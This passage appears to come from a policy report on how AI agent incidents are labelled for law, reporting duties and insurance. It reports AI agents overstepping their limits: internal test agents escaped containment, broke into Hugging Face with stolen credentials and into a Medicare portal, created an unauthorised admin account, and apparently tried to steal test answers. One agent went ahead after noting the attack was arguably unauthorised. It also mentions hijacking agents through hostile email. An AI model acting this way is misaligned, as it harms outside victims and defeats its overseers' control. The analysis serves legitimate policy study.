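The review suggests that the reporting duty should cover, but not be limited to, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. This would have covered the Medicare breach, which involved no malicious person and apparently no personal data. But "misaligned" usually means that a model did something its developer didn't want, which excludes a harmful default that the developer did want. If the final law is limited to the two listed categories, it could therefore fail to cover designed permissiveness. Basing the duty on the harm, and leaving the cause for a later report, would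 avoid this problem.

### Authorisation without intent

Most of these reporting duties depend on harm, while American computer-crime law depends on whether access was permitted. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access".

The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but his department's policy forbade using it for private purposes. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, not by entering a permitted part for a bad reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up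 or down. It did not decide whether a written rule can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

This separates misuse from hacking quite sharply. If the departing employee in the payroll story had the right to open the payroll folder, ordering the assistant to send the file broke the handbook's rules but probably not this Act, though other laws protect confidential data. If only the assistant could open the folder, the case is harder, because *Van Buren* doesn't settle whose access counts.

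The former contractor has an even better defence, because the company had set the assistant to answer anyone who asked. If the company reported a finding of designed permissiveness, that would be useful evidence that the assistant was open to the contractor. A company that wants to call the contractor a hacker therefore has a reason to describe its open settings as a mistake.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly lacked authorisation, since they used stolen credentials. It is harder to show that OpenAI accessed the systems "intentionally", because nobody there told the agents to enter them. If a court applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, it would treat an agent as a tool and the person using it as the one who accessed the computer. In an internal test with no outside user, that would be OpenAI. But this reasoning only identifies who acted and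 doesn't establish intent. A prosecutor might point out that OpenAI let its tests resume on 7 July after finding an administrator account that nobody had authorised, but that looks more like carelessness, or at worst recklessness, than a decision to break into another company.

So this law is worst at handling agent overreach, the label that best describes what OpenAI's models did. Australia may have a similar problem. Information Age reports that when a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

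### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The Australian review suggests a possible new offence, "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls the offence a world first. In November the government was still deciding whether to create it.

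The idea comes from Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people acting on its behalf. As 葉 explains, the Australian version would go further, because the model's harmful conduct would be enough on its own, without an existing crime such as bribery.

A court would then ask what the developer had tested, monitored and restricted, instead of what anyone had intended. It could answer those questions from logs and design documents. But the label would still matter. If an outsider took over an agent by email and the agent then broke into a hospital, the developer would argue that the harmful conduct was the outsider's. The prosecutor would reply that hostile email is a known risk and that reasonable steps include preparing for it. If the law left that dispute unsettled, developers would be encouraged to look for an outsider in every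 incident.

This offence also conflicts somewhat with a duty to report quickly. The first report of an incident would go to the government that might prosecute, and it would contain the best early evidence, so lawyers would probably advise a company to write as little as possible. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting how prosecutors may use a prompt and honest report, though this would be unpopular after a serious harm.

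### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the general public.

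Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended to enter anyone's computer. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that during training and experiments the company deliberately omits or removes the safeguards it puts in its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company's public safety promises were deceptive. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

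According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

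In this report's terms, the state describes designed permissiveness and OpenAI describes agent overreach. Both descriptions can be right because OpenAI left the filters off on purpose and the agents then did something nobody asked for. The court would have to decide whether leaving the filters off was reasonable given how OpenAI contained the test.

OpenAI's point about other labs gives it only a limited defence. If every lab has the same problem, OpenAI was perhaps no more careless than its competitors, which matters to fairness and to what counts as normal practice. But OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every lab has identified. Evidence of what its staff believed in June about how well the test was isolated, and why they believed it, would be more useful to its defence.

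The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $200,000. If each person reached by a false promise about safety were one violation, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The deception claim may therefore be worth far more than the claim about the attack.

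Other states are also pressing OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states and says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. More accurately, the model escaped from an internal test. The difference matters legally because releasing a model means deciding to offer it to the public, and OpenAI hadn't made that decision about the more capable of the two models involved.

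### Insurance

A label can also determine which insurer pays, or whether any does. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers, report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage". Existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies may cover an agent's mistakes without mentioning agents, and insurers haven't charged for that risk, they report.

If the payroll leak came from a break-in, the company would normally claim on a cyber policy, and if the departing employee stole the data, on a policy against employee crime. If the assistant attached the wrong file, the company might have to rely on whatever coverage its professional liability policy provides for errors. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the label that matches its best policy, while the insurer has a reason to dispute that label.

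Insurers are starting to write exclusions for AI. Trout and colleagues think this may be necessary but warn that it leaves businesses without cover when they most need it. An exclusion would give a company reason to label the first version of the payroll leak an outsider's attack, in which the assistant was only the route. The insurer would answer that no file would have left without the assistant. The fault tree shows that both statements are true, so the outcome would depend on whether the policy excludes only losses that an AI system *caused* or any loss in which one was involved.

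### Five days without an attacker

Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. Between those dates, people drew policy lessons from the attack without knowing who was behind it.

In *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, Mogull (2026) recalls that much of the discussion in between turned into a fight over competitiveness and whether the guardrails on American models were "hobbling defenders". Mogull is chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The complaint is that while the attacker uses a model that refuses nothing, a model trained to refuse hacking tasks may also refuse to help the victim, for example when an investigator pastes in hostile code and asks what it does.

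The first half of that argument still holds after the correction, because a refusal hampers a defender equally whoever the attacker is. The attacking models did have weaker restrictions than the public gets, as the second half claimed, but only because OpenAI itself had removed restrictions.

Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a jailbroken commercial one, but both guesses were wrong. On 21 July it emerged that the models belonged to a company that keeps its weights private, so people could no longer cite the intrusion as a reason to restrict open-weight models. Stronger defences against jailbreaking would have made no difference, because the developer had switched the filters off for a test. The incident is therefore not evidence either way about how dangerous open-weight models or jailbreaks are.

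The corrected account pointed to different policies. Mogull argues that the important questions are why the containment failed and who bears the damage from such failures, since Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the experiment. He compares the necessary precautions to those for dangerous biological research.

Mogull's article later needed a correction of its own, because it says that the models broke in to steal the test's answers, a motive that METR's report in August made doubtful. The case for better containment is unaffected, since a test environment should hold an agent whatever its motive. But a proposal to hide answer keys more carefully, which would have seemed sensible in July, would have seemed rather pointless by September.

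A legislator who has to respond in the first week after an incident could ask whether a proposal would still make sense if the attacker turned out to be someone else. Requiring victims to keep their logs clearly would, but restricting a particular kind of model would not.

### The attack on the FCC that never happened

The closest earlier case did not involve AI. On the night of 7 May 2017, the comedian John Oliver asked television viewers to send the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, comments supporting net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The FCC's comment system slowed badly. The next day the agency's chief information officer, David Bray, announced that the system had suffered multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it unusable.

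In August 2018 the FCC's inspector general published a report that found there had been no such attack. A rush of viewers and flaws in the system's design had slowed it. The inspector general also found that the agency had given Congress misleading answers, and referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who declined to bring charges.

A surge of real visitors and a surge of hostile traffic look much alike on a graph of visits per minute, so the first guess was understandable. But comparing the traffic with the time of the broadcast would have been an easy early check. The label also affected the choice of remedy. Blocking traffic, as one would in an attack, would have shut out members of the public who were trying to comment on a proposed rule, when a weak system needs more capacity.

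The FCC's account took 15 months to correct, while the account of who had attacked Hugging Face took five days. This is probably in part because two companies held independent records of the July attack and could compare them, whereas the FCC held nearly all the evidence about its own system. In December 2017, with the attack story still uncorrected, the FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules. Nothing shows that the label changed the vote, but throughout the debate the public had a false explanation of why people had struggled to comment.

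### The word "rogue"

"Rogue" has been an influential label in the 2026 cases. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the Australian prime minister's press release about "a rogue AI agent" that had infiltrated government websites.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that calling agents "rogue" excuses companies by shifting responsibility from the people who set up the task to the program that carried it out. In Higgins's view, the word implies that software decided on its own to do something forbidden, when it appears that nobody had barred the agents from hacking. OpenAI could have told them to find information without entering private servers. Mogull makes a related point, that the model did "precisely what we asked it to do".

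The objection to the word "rogue" is partly right. The word leaves out that the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It also suggests a single bad agent, as if OpenAI could have fixed the problem by switching it off.

The factual claims behind the objection are weaker. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had instructions to use one specific weakness in each target, and one of them wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised before going ahead. It is hard to describe that as doing precisely what anyone asked. Higgins's remedy also looks optimistic, since instructions had already failed to restrain these agents. Higgins quotes a newspaper report that cites researchers as saying the agents' task was mundane data collection and they turned to hacking when they got stuck. This is meant to show that nothing rogue happened, but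 it could equally describe what people mean by "rogue".

Defenders of the term "rogue" can argue that it usefully identifies behaviour nobody intended. If every such incident were recorded as an ordinary failure of access controls, companies would tighten the controls and might never ask why the model tried to bypass them. OpenAI made roughly that mistake when its staff treated the unauthorised administrator account as a simple break-in.

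The law on employers' liability draws a similar distinction. An employer is usually liable when an employee does harm while trying to do the job, even in a forbidden way. In 2014 an auditor at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online because he had a grudge against the company. Staff sued Morrisons, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

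Courts haven't extended this rule to software, and there are good reasons to be careful about treating a program as an employee. But the comparison shows why "rogue" is a misleading excuse. OpenAI had told its agent to research medical spending, and the break-in was a bad way of doing that job, not an attack motivated by hostility to Medicare. If an employee had done the same at work, calling them rogue would have done little to help their employer avoid liability.

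An incident report doesn't need the word "rogue". Instead of "a rogue agent hacked Medicare", the writer can put "an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, broke into the portal, which nobody had asked it to do, while researching medical spending". The longer sentence identifies the company, the missing safeguards, the task and the overreach, and a reader can check each of them separately.
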